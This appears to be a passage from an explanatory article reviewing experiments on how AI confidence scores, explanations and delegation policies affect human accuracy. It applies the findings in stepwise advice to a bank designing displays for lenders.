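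Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared some of these prompts with other displays. Their 108 participants made 20 choices about meals for people with diabetes. For each choice, they answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, then saw it again with one of six additions. Eighteen people saw each addition.

| Addition | Did accuracy improve? |
|---|---|
| AI's confidence | Yes (p = 0.004) |
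| Text explanation, visual explanation | One did (p = 0.018), the other didn't (p = 0.673) |
| Chart of the AI's and the person's past performance | Borderline (p = 0.092) |
| Questions from the AI about its suggestion | Not significantly (p = 0.302) |
| Asking people to state their own confidence and guess the AI's | Not significantly (p = 0.674) |

The article is inconsistent about which form of explanation helped, so that row is of little use. The result for confidence is clearer, but the display also included an estimate of how likely the participant was to be right. This gave people both figures they needed to compare, which may have helped more than the AI's figure alone.

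The experiment was a poor test of prompts to think first, because all participants had already answered alone before seeing the AI's advice. One participant who had to state their confidence said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase". The experiment also had only 18 people per group, so it could not reliably detect differences between displays smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations.

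Answering first did not protect these participants from bad advice. They gave up a correct first answer 46% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one, at least as often as they corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right (42%).

Showing the AI's reasons in a later step may not help either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the explanations that raised confidence but not accuracy didn't help people catch errors. When the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. On this evidence, a bank shouldn't rely on an initial answer as a safeguard.

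### Adapting the display to the person

Need for cognition is a personality trait that psychologists measure with a short questionnaire about how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who score high might check explanations more carefully. Cau and Spano describe a 2021 nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people high in the trait generally did better than others, even though they liked and trusted simple explanations more than prompts that encouraged them to think.

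Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, re-analysed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications. All of them saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw how much each fact counted in the applicant's case (a local explanation), while others saw general rules or a summary of the model. When the AI was right, local explanations and high confidence both improved accuracy. The estimates imply that accuracy was 49% with a general explanation and low confidence, and 81% with a local explanation and high confidence.

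When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, local explanations reduced copying of its error from about 28% to 11% among people low in need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking), but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people high in it. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking used the listed facts to justify the AI's answer.

This reversal rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The percentages also don't match the article's regression table, which implies a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80% for job applications. The direction is the same, but the size of the effect is unclear. The larger loan study, which supplied some of the data, had 288 participants judge eight applications each and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between the two kinds of people. Jones and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition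 were the best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion. A bank that gave lenders a personality test and adjusted their screens accordingly could easily make their decisions worse.

Explanations can also change how much people feel a decision is their own. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 business students ten workplace scenarios with an AI's recommendation. Half the students saw a brief statement, and the others saw six to eight bullet points of reasons. Those who saw the bullet points rated their autonomy slightly lower (3.73 compared with 3.84 on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations). The two groups had similar attitudes towards working with AI.

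Among students who scored high on openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity, the difference went the other way (3.95 with reasons and 3.89 without), but a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The students also rated how they would feel about hypothetical decisions, so the experiment didn't measure whether their decisions were good. Still, the result fits the finding by Matschak and colleagues that people who held an AI responsible for the outcome made more harmful switches. A bank could ask lenders to write their own reason for each decision and check whether those reasons merely copy what is on the screen.

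### When people hand over to the AI

A lender could let the AI handle some applications alone instead of weighing each recommendation. *AI, Take the Wheel* describes how 23 experienced quiz players made this kind of choice in two tournaments with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, an AI could answer for its team without anyone checking, unless the team had muted it. In the other part, the team answered first, saw two AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

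An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. The researchers estimated that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than ideal. By then, the team had often lost points because of the AI's wrong answers.

People naturally judge an adviser by its recent results, but these are noisy. An adviser that is right 78% of the time will make at least three errors in ten cases about 38% of the time, and a lender who sees such a run may abandon a good adviser. The bank has the full record, so it is better placed than an individual lender to decide which cases the AI should handle.

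In the second part of the game, teams improved from 42.8% accuracy on their own to 81.7% after seeing the AIs' answers. When a team chose an answer because of the confidence scores, it was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when it relied on its own knowledge of the subject. Different developers had built the AIs, so a confidence score of 90% from one didn't mean the same as 90% from another.

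When the AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time in early rounds and 75.0% in later ones. This fits the idea that people learn from results, but the questions changed from round to round and teams could choose different AIs, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

### Letting the AI decide its confident cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out which cases an AI should decide alone and then tested the answer. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false, and could search the web. They also saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, after the researchers had adjusted the estimate to be well calibrated.

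If the AI gives a statement a probability x of being true, its own answer will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers measured V(x), the share of right answers that people gave when they saw x. The rule is then:

let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise, let the person decide

The first stage gave these estimates for three values of x:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone right | People shown the probability right |
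|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure and less accurate than it when it was fairly sure. They also put in less effort when the AI was surer, spending about 40% less time on a statement it was certain was true than on one it gave a 50% probability. The lost effort did only modest harm. The main problem was that people were too sure of their own information, and 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's figure properly would have added only 0.1.

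By this rule, the AI should decide whenever its probability is below 33% or above 69%, which leaves people with a little under half of the statements. In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants tried this policy and four others:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, people otherwise | AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, people otherwise | No case-by-case probability | 74.7% |
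| People | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| People | AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| People | No case-by-case probability | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. The first policy scored 1.6 points higher, a small but reliable synergy, and cut the time people spent on each statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Adjusting the policy to individual differences, such as people's accuracy on the first few statements, would hardly have improved it.

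The participants were amateurs, and professionals may err differently. Agarwal and colleagues note that radiologists in an earlier study gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident in their own judgement. A bank would therefore have to measure V(x) with its own lenders.

It would also have to change the rule, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The lender in the earlier examples breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, so the close cases are those near 80%. At 50%, the model is as uncertain as it can be about repayment, but refusal is clearly the better choice. To grant that loan, the lender would need evidence four times as likely to come from someone who will repay as from someone who won't. At 78%, evidence only 1.13 times as likely would be enough. A bank that sent its lenders the cases nearest 50% would be having them review applicants for whom new evidence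 is less likely to change the decision.

### Is the AI's confidence worth showing?

If the AI may decide its confident cases, its confidence helps mainly by determining which cases people receive. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could be chance (p = 0.44). People learn little from a probability close to 50% except that the case is hard, and they could infer that from having received it.

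Showing the AI's probability is worthwhile if people must make every decision. In the experiment, it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, and three levels worked as well as exact figures. Those levels were shown as percentages, so the experiment isn't evidence for coloured lights or words such as "likely". The probability also conveyed both the AI's answer and its confidence, and nobody saw the answer alone, so the gain can't all be attributed to showing confidence.

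Even when they saw the AI's probability, people who decided every case scored a point below the AI, and better models widen this gap. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage estimates to project results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements, while people who saw its probability and decided every case would be right on 83.0%. The best policy would still send people 13.9% of the statements, but would beat the model alone by less than half a point. Nobody has tested this projection with people. If it holds, the case for human review of such tasks will depend more on accountability, or on facts that only people have, than on higher average accuracy.

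### Choosing a display step by step

A bank could apply these findings in the following order.

1. **Measure the lenders and the AI separately on the same closed files.** Calculate accuracy for each level of the AI's confidence and each main group of applicants. If the AI's wrong answers come with about as much confidence as its right ones, as they did for GPT-5-mini in the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence can't be used to sort cases or warn lenders.

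2. **Decide who decides.** Where the law and the bank's rules allow it, let the AI handle the cases in which it does better alone than lenders do with its help, counting the cost of each kind of error. Have lenders review a random sample of these cases without seeing the AI's decision. The policy is failing if the sample contains more errors than the AI's confidence implied, or if errors cluster in one group of applicants.

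3. **Find out what lenders know that the AI doesn't.** If they have met the applicant or read the original documents, show which inputs the AI used and which were missing, and link each reason to its source. If they have only the same data as the AI, reasons are more likely to persuade than to inform, as they did with Khanna and colleagues' medical students. Watch for acceptance of wrong advice rising along with acceptance of correct advice.

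4. **Show confidence where it could change a decision.** That means cases in which the lender is sometimes more reliable than the AI and sometimes less. Put the lenders' own record on similar cases beside the AI's figure, since people misjudge themselves as well as the adviser. The display isn't working if lenders still overrule high-confidence advice and are usually wrong when they do.

5. **Choose when the advice appears.** Ask for an answer first if errors are costly and there is time to think. If first answers become hasty, or lenders drop right answers as readily as wrong ones, the extra step is only costing time.

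6. **Let lenders see results.** Start with closed files, include enough of the AI's errors to learn from, and add the outcomes of real loans as they arrive. Lenders who rely equally on the adviser where it is strong and where it is weak haven't learned the difference. Those who abandon it after a few bad loans have learned too much from too little.

7. **Test the whole arrangement against the recommendation alone.** Record acceptance of correct advice and error recovery separately, and don't count higher ratings of trust or understanding as success. Repeat the test after a few months and whenever the model changes, because a display can stop helping once people have practised, as quotations did in the study by Jain and colleagues.
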